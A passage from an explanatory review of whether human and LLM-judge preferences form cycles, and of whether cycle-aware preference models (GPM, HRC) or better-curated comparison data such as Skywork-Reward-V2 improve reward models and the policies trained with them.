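For example, if someone's two answers about a pair differ 18% of the time, their error rate for that pair is 10%. Each pair has its own error rate. The model then estimates how often the person held each of the eight possible patterns of true preference, including the two cycles. The estimated patterns can change between sessions.

In Butler and Pogrebna's data, this method attributed 11% of the patterns to true preferences for the most probable winner and about 18% to the opposite cycle. Some cycles therefore remained after correcting for mistakes, and the evidence for them was statistically significant in four of the 11 triples.

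Birnbaum could not tell from those data whether everyone cycled occasionally or a few people did so consistently, so he ran a longer experiment. Students answered questions about four of the triples in 30 short sessions, with each choice appearing twice per session. He excluded two who seemed to answer at random. Of the remaining 22, seven showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least some of the time, but 20 mostly followed transitive patterns. Across all participants and triples, 14% of true patterns were cyclic under the model.

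A few people were very consistent. One participant held the most-probable-winner cycle an estimated 95% of the time. Another gave varied answers for 21 sessions and then followed that cycle without exception in the last eight. The second participant's overall choice rates passed the test for a mixture of rankings in all four triples, because the earlier answers masked the later cycle.

The results also depend heavily on the setup. For the triple with lotteries X, Y and Z above, the model estimated that 51% of true patterns were the opposite cycle in Butler and Pogrebna's data, compared with 2% in Birnbaum's experiment. Birnbaum used the same amounts in dollars, but a single draw determined the prize of both lotteries, whereas Butler and Pogrebna's lotteries were independent. This may have changed how people compared the lotteries, though the participants also differed.

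### What response times add

At the University of Zurich, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2023), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, used the time people take to choose. People usually decide faster when they strongly prefer one option. Let $V$ be the strength of someone's preference for $x$ over $y$ at the moment of choice, with negative values favoring $y$. The person chooses $x$ when $V$ is positive, and chooses faster when $V$ is further from zero. Their underlying preference is the average of $V$, which equals

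$$\mathbb{E}[V] = \int_0^\infty \big[P(V>s)-P(V<-s)\big]\,ds.$$

Each value of $s$ corresponds to a time limit, with larger values giving shorter limits. $P(V>s)$ is the probability that the person chooses $x$ within that limit, and $P(V<-s)$ is the same for $y$. If $x$ is the more likely choice within every time limit, the average must favor $x$, whatever the distribution of the noise. If someone chooses $x$ in 14 of 20 trials but the four fastest choices are all for $y$, the method is inconclusive, because a few strong impulses toward $y$ could outweigh many weak ones toward $x$.

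The researchers applied this method to two existing experiments with gambles. In one, 60 people made 960 choices each, and in the other, 30 people made 200 choices each in a brain scanner. The researchers examined every loop of three or more gambles and kept the loops where the method could determine the preference in every pair.

| | 60-person experiment | 30-person experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Loops with every preference determined | 20.8% | 54.3% |
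| Share of those loops that were cyclic | 19.2% | 13.8% |
| Loops in which majority choices were cyclic | 20.8% | 15.4% |
| Share of majority cycles confirmed as preferences | 19.2% | 39.6% |

The method therefore confirmed cyclic preferences in roughly 4% of all loops in the larger experiment and 6% to 8% in the smaller one. Noise could explain the remaining majority cycles, but the method didn't show that it did. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in a later version of *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, add a simpler check based on response times, since mistakes should be more common in slow, difficult choices. In 54% of majority cycles in the first experiment and 90% in the second, every choice was faster than the person's median.

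Alós-Ferrer and colleagues say their approach settles the debate, but it depends on people choosing faster when their preference is stronger. Suppose an annotator moves at random among the three rankings in Condorcet's example, each giving rewards of 2, 1 and 0 to its first, second and third options. A beats B by one point in two of the rankings and loses by two points in the third. If bigger gaps produce faster choices, B's wins are the fastest and the method is correctly inconclusive. But if the annotator answers equally quickly whatever the gap, A is ahead of B at every time limit, as B is of C and C is of A, so the method wrongly reports a cyclic preference.

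Sampling error is another concern, because the theorem assumes that the researcher knows the true choice rates and response times. In the smaller experiment, each person saw each pair 20 times. If someone guessed every time, at speeds unrelated to their answers, one option would never fall behind in about 35% of such sets of 20 choices. A quarter of the three-gamble loops built from these accidental results would be cycles. Guessing can't explain most of the determined preferences, but it could have produced some of the confirmed cycles.

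### Why the verdicts differ

The researchers disagree partly because they make different assumptions about how a person's choices vary. The table shows what one would conclude about four imaginary people using each of three methods, given unlimited data.

| The person's true preferences | Majority choices | Mixture of rankings | True and error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking, with error rates of 10%, 10% and 30% | transitive | cyclic | transitive |
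| Condorcet's three rankings, changing between sessions | cyclic | transitive | transitive |
| Condorcet's three rankings, changing with every choice | cyclic | transitive | cyclic |
| A cycle, its reverse and a ranking, changing between sessions | transitive | transitive | cyclic |

The mixture test misclassifies the first person because it doesn't allow for mistakes. It also fails to detect the fourth person's two opposite cycles, which cancel out. The true-and-error model classifies both correctly but misclassifies the third person. This person's ranking changes with every choice, so each answer is independent of the last, and they choose A over B two-thirds of the time. A fixed cycle with an error rate of one third would produce the same pattern of answers. Because the model assumes that preferences don't change within a session, it attributes the answers to a fixed cycle.

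The dispute therefore depends on how quickly preferences change. Birnbaum's data suggest they change slowly. For 21 of his 22 participants, answers tended to differ more as the gap between sessions grew, and the trend was significant for 15 of them. If people drew a new ranking for every choice, the gap would make no difference. The trend supports his method over the mixture test, although three participants' answers did not fit his model either.

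The studies also had different aims. Regenwetter and colleagues used transitivity as the null hypothesis, so they counted occasional cycles as compatible with it. Butler and Pogrebna looked for options that would produce cycles. It can therefore be true both that most people's choices between gambles follow rankings most of the time and that some people have real cycles among carefully chosen options. The evidence for those cycles is fairly good, but it doesn't show how often they would occur among ordinary options.

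### What is known about text

No published dataset of preferences between language model responses appears to settle whether individual people have cyclic preferences. That would require one person to judge all three pairs among three responses, more than once. Datasets with two responses per prompt don't have a third response to compare. The InstructGPT annotators ranked responses and the PRISM annotators rated them one at a time, and neither format can record a cycle.

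A larger dataset doesn't solve this problem by itself. In a large collection of human preferences such as LFQA-HP-1M, which compares long answers to questions, a cycle in the combined judgments could come from disagreement between annotators. Even a cycle in one annotator's judgments could result from a mistake if they made each comparison only once. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* came closer by repeating comparisons, but it didn't test whether one person's choices among three responses were consistent.

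In the gambling experiments, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found that the most common cycles involved a series of small trade-offs. People repeatedly gave up a little money for slightly better odds, then accepted much worse odds for a much larger prize, which brought them back to the start. Annotators might behave similarly when each answer in a series is slightly shorter and less complete than the one before. They might prefer each answer to the previous one, yet prefer the first to the last. A reward model trained only on comparisons between neighboring answers would then give the shortest one the highest score. Nobody has shown that annotators do this, and cycles could be rarer with text than with gambles because one response is often clearly wrong.

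### Cycles in language models used as judges

Developers increasingly ask language models to compare responses, and cycles are much easier to measure in these judgments than in people's. In two 2026 studies, 0.8% to 4.1% and 4.7% to 15.3% of triples were cyclic, all below the 25% expected from random answers. In the first study, 33% to 50% of documents still had at least one cycle, because a document can contain many triples. For example, eight responses form 56 triples, so if each triple had an independent 1% chance of being cyclic, 43% of documents would contain a cycle.

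In Chawla and colleagues' tests, a mixture of several orderings predicted language models' choices better than a single ordering did. This matters to developers who turn AI feedback into a single reward.

But these results are not evidence that people have cyclic preferences. A language model learns from text by many people with different views, so its choices could reflect disagreement among them. It can also react to the order of the responses or the wording of the instructions in ways that people don't. Repeating the question is also less informative with a model than with a person. If the developer always takes the model's most probable answer, an identical prompt should produce the same answer each time, even if that answer is a mistake. The error rate would then appear to be zero, and every cycle would look like a true preference.

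### An experiment that could settle the matter

A good experiment would use triples of responses that differ in two or three known ways, such as completeness and length. Some triples would contain a series of small trade-offs, to show whether cycles are possible, and others would come from ordinary training data, to show how common cycles are. Each annotator would judge all three pairs twice in one session, with other comparisons in between and the responses in random positions, and would repeat this over several days. Annotators should be able to say that they have no preference.

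Repeating all three comparisons makes mistakes much easier to rule out. Suppose annotators have fixed rankings and an error rate of 20% on every pair. They would produce a cycle in 16% of triples but the same cycle twice in only 1.7%, or about 17 of 1,000 triples. If 10% of the triples involved truly cyclic preferences with the same error rate, the expected number of repeated cycles would rise to about 42. Real error rates would vary, so the researchers would have to estimate them separately for each pair.

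Repetition alone can't distinguish a fixed cycle from a ranking that changes with every choice, as the third person in the table shows. For some triples, the researchers could put all three comparisons on one screen and let annotators revise their answers. Someone whose ranking changes from moment to moment should give three consistent answers, while someone with a cyclic preference could keep the cycle. People might remove a cycle just to look consistent, so a cycle that remained would be more informative than one that disappeared.

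The researchers could also point out any remaining cycles and ask whether the annotator wanted to change an answer. If most annotators did, a developer would have some reason to train on the revised ranking. If most kept the cycle after seeing it, it would be much harder to justify treating the cycle as noise.

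## Does replacing the reward model change the trained language model?

Even if some people's preferences form cycles, a developer has little reason to replace the reward model unless doing so produces a better policy. Researchers have compared reward models with their replacements by testing their predictions and by training policies on each. The results depend heavily on whether someone deliberately added cycles to the data.

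### Artificial cycles

Zhang and colleagues tested their General Preference Model (GPM), which gives each response a short list of numbers instead of one score, on preferences that form a cycle. They built these cycles from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI ratings of responses for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. Given three responses to a prompt, they might record that A beats B for honesty, B beats C for helpfulness and C beats A for truthfulness. On four such datasets, with 216 to 363 examples each, the GPM predicted every preference correctly, while Bradley-Terry reward models got 50% to 63% right.

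A score can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so a reward model's accuracy on these cycles can't exceed 67%. Three of the four reward models came close to that limit, though Zhang and colleagues liken the reward models' results to random guessing. The GPM's perfect result confirms that it can represent cycles, but it isn't evidence that annotators have cyclic preferences, because the researchers created the cycles by changing the criterion from pair to pair.

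Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, made the task harder by adding a fourth response that beats the other three. A GPM with two numbers per response can't represent these preferences. When the responses are drawn as arrows, as before, the three in the cycle surround the origin, so no fourth arrow can have all of them on its counterclockwise side. Four numbers per response are enough, because two can describe the cycle and the other two can put the fourth response ahead.

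Huang and colleagues instead add an ordinary reward to the GPM and call the result the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC). On the artificial data, the HRC learned faster than a GPM with four-number embeddings and ended up more accurate. They also claim that, at any embedding size, there are cycles that a GPM can't represent together with a response that beats every response in the cycle. Their proof doesn't establish this for embeddings of four numbers or more, because it spreads a simple cycle over all the numbers when the cycle needs only two, which would leave the rest free to represent the winning response. The added reward therefore seems to make such patterns easier to learn, though a larger GPM could represent them too.

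### Splitting preferences into two parts

HRC is based on a way of splitting any table of preferences. Write $s(y,y')$ for the log-odds that $y$ beats $y'$, and $f(y)$ for the average of $s(y,y')$ over all responses, counting $y$ against itself as zero. Then

$$s(y,y') = \big[f(y)-f(y')\big] + c(y,y').$$

The part in brackets is transitive and has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model. The cyclic part, $c$, is whatever remains, and it averages to zero for every response. For the earlier cycle with rates of 80%, 70% and 60%, the split looks like this:

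| Pair | Log-odds | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.39 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| B over C | 0.85 | −0.03 | 0.88 |
| C over A | 0.41 | −0.47 | 0.88 |

The transitive part puts A well ahead of the other two responses. The cyclic part is the same for every step around the cycle, and alone would make each response beat the next 71% of the time.

The name "cyclic" is slightly misleading, because this part can be above zero when the preferences contain no cycle. It shows only that Bradley-Terry doesn't fit. Suppose A beats B and B beats C 73.1% of the time, and A beats C 75% of the time. The majorities rank A first, B second and C third. But the log-odds are 1, 1 and 1.10, and Bradley-Terry requires the third to equal the sum of the first two, which is 2. The split therefore assigns 0.30 to each step of the loop from A to B to C and back to A.

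The split also measures how much of a dataset is cyclic in this sense, because the squares of the two parts add up to the squares of the log-odds. In the table, the cyclic part accounts for 83% of the total. Huang and colleagues don't report this share for real preference data, and it can't be inferred from the trained model either. The component of HRC meant for cycles contains only cycles if the embeddings average to zero. In one trained model the average was (0.13, −0.51), about half the length of a single embedding, so this component also ranked responses.

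### Predicting ordinary preferences

Both teams trained their models on about 80,000 comparisons published by the developer Skywork AI. They then tested them on RewardBench, which checks whether a model prefers the better of two responses in areas such as chat, safety and reasoning. The table gives the highest percentage of correct choices for each type of model.

| Network and team | Bradley-Terry | GPM | HRC |
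|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Zhang and colleagues | 74.9 | 82.3 | – |
| Gemma 2B, Huang and colleagues | 79.8 | 81.0 | 82.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Zhang and colleagues | 90.6 | 91.9 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Huang and colleagues | 90.5 | 91.1 | 92.0 |

With the smaller network, the GPM's lead fell from 7.4 points to 1.2 when Huang and colleagues repeated the training, mainly because their reward model did better than the original one. Much of the original gain therefore came from comparing the GPM with a weak baseline.

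RewardBench 2 is harder and usually requires picking the best of four responses. With the 8B network, the reward model and the GPM both scored 70.1 and HRC scored 71.0. Huang and colleagues highlight the questions with several equally good answers, where HRC beat the reward model by 74.51% to 73.53%, a difference of one question out of 102. Removing individual parts of HRC's design changed its overall average by −1.1 to +0.6 points, so its 0.9-point lead could easily be due to random variation in training.

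Preference cycles can't explain these gains. The benchmarks separate good responses from bad ones, so a single score could in principle get every question right. The gains may come from the extra numbers making the network easier to train.

### Swapping the preference model during training

Better predictions matter only if they lead to a better policy. Both teams tested for this effect by changing the preference model and keeping the training method fixed. They used SPPO, a self-play method that compares several of the current policy's responses to each prompt and makes the likely winners more probable. Zhang and colleagues also used their own variant, GPO, which averages log-odds instead of win rates.

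They started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, a model from 2024, and tested the policies on AlpacaEval 2.0. In this benchmark, a language model judges whether a policy's response is better than one from GPT-4 Turbo. Such judges tend to favor long responses, so the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate. These are the results after three rounds of training, with Bradley-Terry first and the GPM second:

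| Preference model and method | Win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Extra length with GPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SPPO | 42.1 → 45.6 | 40.0 → 36.1 | 17% |
| 2B, GPO | 44.2 → 48.3 | 42.2 → 37.7 | 20% |
| 8B, SPPO | 40.9 → 41.6 | 42.6 → 39.5 | 22% |
| 8B, GPO | 38.6 → 41.5 | 40.4 → 39.0 | 65% |

In all 12 such comparisons across the three rounds, the GPM led to a higher raw win rate but also to longer responses. Its length-controlled win rate was lower in 10 of them. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers in two-turn conversations, the GPM led to a higher score in only four.

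Zhang and colleagues suggest that the GPM may be better at recognizing the value of comprehensive answers. This is possible, but a preference model that had only learned to favor longer answers would produce the same results. After one round of training adjusted for length, the length-controlled win rates were practically identical, at 45.55% for the GPM and 45.51% for Bradley-Terry.

The absolute win rates also depend on the judge. When GPT-4o mini replaced GPT-4 Turbo, the win rate of the first Bradley-Terry policy in the table rose from 42% to 67% for the same responses. The GPM's length-controlled win rate after three rounds was still lower in all four settings.

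Huang and colleagues ran the same kind of test with HRC. Their policies started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and again trained for three rounds. The table compares Bradley-Terry with HRC when both use ordinary SPPO. Arena-Hard is another benchmark judged by a language model, with harder prompts.

| Benchmark | 2B: Bradley-Terry | 2B: HRC | 8B: Bradley-Terry | 8B: HRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) | 40.1 | 43.0 | 40.6 | 40.6 |
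| Arena-Hard (%) | 40.9 | 43.6 | 43.7 | 44.6 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 8.08 | 8.11 | 7.99 | 8.21 |

HRC did at least as well in every comparison, but most of the differences were small, and the gain on AlpacaEval almost disappeared with the larger preference model. The choice of preference model mattered less than training at all, since training with the small Bradley-Terry model had already raised the length-controlled win rate from 33.1% to 40.1%.

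The paper's headline figure is higher, at 44.75%, but it comes from changing the training method as well. The new method, DSPPO, varies the weights of the two parts of the preference from round to round. In round $t$ it uses

$$\Big(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt t}\Big)\times\text{transitive part} + \Big(1-\frac{1}{\sqrt t}\Big)\times\text{cyclic part}.$$

In the first round, the cyclic part has a weight of zero, so the policy trains on the reward alone. In the second round, the cyclic part has a weight of 0.29 and the reward 1.71. In the third, the weights are 0.42 and 1.58. The policy with the best result therefore learned mostly from the reward, which is an ordinary score.

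Other results from the same experiments also suggest that most of the improvement comes from the score. With the 8B preference model, the reverse schedule, which uses only the cyclic part in the first round, reached 38.7% after three rounds, compared with 41.9% for the recommended schedule. After the first round, policies trained without the cyclic part had higher length-controlled win rates than those trained with both parts at equal weight, by 0.6 points with the 2B preference model and 1.3 with the 8B one. On Arena-Hard, however, leaving out the cyclic part lowered results by 2.6 points with the 2B model and raised them by 0.3 with the 8B one. The paper doesn't include a run that used only HRC's reward in all three rounds, which would have been a useful control.

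An experiment on a larger policy, Gemma 2 9B, also changed both the preference model and the training algorithm. HRC with DSPPO reached 52.2% and Bradley-Terry with SPPO reached 48.8%, but it's unclear how much of the difference came from the preference model.

Huang and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4o mini, against a human evaluator, who agreed with it on 442 of 500 pairs. Two other GPT models ranked the main methods in the same order. This makes it less likely that the results depend on one judge's quirks, but it doesn't show that cycles were involved. In the SPPO experiments, each prompt had five responses, which form ten sets of three, so the researchers could easily have counted how often the preference model placed three responses in a cycle. They don't report this count. If it were close to zero, any improvement would have to come from something else, such as better rankings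 or different estimates of how strongly people prefer one response to another.

### How much better data helps

A developer can also keep the Bradley-Terry model and improve the comparisons. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million comparisons, mostly from public datasets, and selected 26 million of them to train eight reward models with at most 8 billion parameters each.

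The selection had two stages. In the first, annotators checked a small part of the data. They had to check facts with a search engine and test code by having a language model run it, but they made the final decision themselves. Language models then labeled similar comparisons, using some of the human judgments as examples. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels, tested it against the human judgments, and looked for more data like the cases it got wrong. They repeated this eight times and accumulated about a million comparisons.

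The second stage was automatic. The researchers trained another reward model only on comparisons that people had checked. They kept a new comparison if its label agreed with this model and with either the language model judges or the best reward model from the first stage. They discarded the rest, about 14 million, and later tried reusing discarded comparisons with the winner and loser swapped.

This lets readers compare the effect of a new preference model with that of new data. The models below all start from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the figures are average scores on RewardBench 2.

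| Preference model | Training data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, by Huang and colleagues | 80,000 comparisons | 70.1 |
| GPM, by Huang and colleagues | 80,000 comparisons | 70.1 |
| HRC, by Huang and colleagues | 80,000 comparisons | 71.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, by Liu and colleagues | 26 million selected comparisons | 84.1 |
| Bradley-Terry, by Liu and colleagues | the same, plus reversed comparisons | 86.5 |

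Changing the form of the model added at most 0.9 points, while changing the data added about 14. The data change also took far more resources, and the teams used different training settings. But the amount of data alone doesn't explain the larger gain. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million unselected comparisons to the starting data didn't improve the results, while about 290,000 selected ones were enough to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

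The information and tools annotators had also made a large difference. Liu and colleagues started from a reward model with an average benchmark score of 71.0. They gained 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, 1.1 when annotators also had a description of what a good answer would need, and 3.2 when they could use search engines and other tools as well. This fits the earlier argument that annotators reward the wrong things when they can't check what a model did.

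The new reward models' improvement carried over to the language models trained with them. Liu and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with different reward models and averaged its scores on four benchmarks. The model scored 33.2 after training to imitate good responses. Further training with their previous 8B reward model lowered the score to 31.6, while using the new 8B reward model instead raised it to 40.9. The training prompts came from the researchers' own data pool, which may favor the new reward models.

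The same experiment suggests that a small gain on RewardBench may not predict how much the policy will improve. The previous 8B reward model scored 93.1 on that benchmark and the new 4B one scored 93.4, yet the policy trained with the new one scored much higher, at 38.2 against 31.6.

### What selection does to disagreement and cycles

In the second stage, the researchers kept only comparisons that agreed with a reward model. No score can fit a cycle, in which annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so the filter removed at least one comparison from every cycle. The final reward models fit the data well partly because the researchers had removed what a score can't fit. The success of the selected data therefore doesn't show that annotators' preferences follow a score.

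The selection also favored comparisons with a clear answer, because annotators prioritized objective and uncontroversial cases and dropped those they couldn't decide. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their strict guidelines may miss minority preferences and that some discarded comparisons may have been good.

Their agreement figures reflect this. They measured how often different ways of judging matched the labels that people had checked:

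| Method | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar labeled examples | 93% | 84% |
| People without language model tools | 81% | 76% |

On subjective questions, people working without the tools disagreed with the checked labels about a quarter of the time. Language models given similar examples agreed with the labels 84% of the time, but those examples came from the same set of labels and followed the same guidelines. The 84% therefore measures how well the models learned the guidelines, which may differ from what a typical user would choose.

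In a separate test, the new 8B reward model agreed with human judgments 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. This is evidence that the selected data captured something people care about, but a model with a high average can still get one group's preferences wrong. Liu and colleagues also noticed in early experiments that mixing opposite preferences made reward models rely on superficial features such as formatting, a finding they describe as under-studied.

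None of these studies trained a GPM or HRC on the 26 million selected comparisons. Such a test could show whether a richer preference model still helps when the data are good. A fair test would also include the contested comparisons that the filter removed, because a richer model could help most with those.

### What developers use besides reward models

Comparisons now supply only part of the reward in language model training. Liu and colleagues describe reward models as a standard component, but also report growing interest in rewards based on checks a program can run, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests. These rewards can't produce cycles, because the program checks each response on its own.

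Language models can also act as judges, scoring one response or choosing between two. Some write out their reasoning first, which takes more computation than a reward model but can help with hard problems. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons with objectively correct answers, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini got 86.2% right at its highest setting, and the 8B reward model trained on the 26 million comparisons got 80.0%. o3-mini did much better on code (100% against 78.6%) but worse on knowledge questions (67.5% against 76.6%). Much stronger language models have appeared since these tests in 2025, so judges may now do better relative to reward models.

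Another option is a written rubric, which breaks a request into separate requirements. A judge might check whether a summary stays under 200 words, mentions the main result and avoids jargon. LMUnit, which uses this method, scored 82.1 on RewardBench 2 with a 72-billion-parameter network, about two points below the best 8B reward model trained without reversed comparisons. If the developer adds up the results with fixed weights, a rubric also gives each response a single score, which rules out cycles. Somebody still has to choose the weights, and people who disagree about length or tone will also disagree about how to weight them.

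Comparisons remain useful for qualities that nobody can write a complete test for, such as tone, the right amount of detail, or the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. They also matter for tasks with a correct answer. Wen and colleagues found that training on correctness alone can leave explanations unconvincing.

AI judges can supply most of these comparisons, but they seem to need guidance from human judgments. When Liu and colleagues let language models select the data on their own, the reward model's average score improved by only 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 when people selected it. Showing the language models similar examples that people had labeled added another 0.9 points. The researchers lacked the resources to run the newest reasoning models over the whole dataset, so it is unclear how much of the human work those models could replace.
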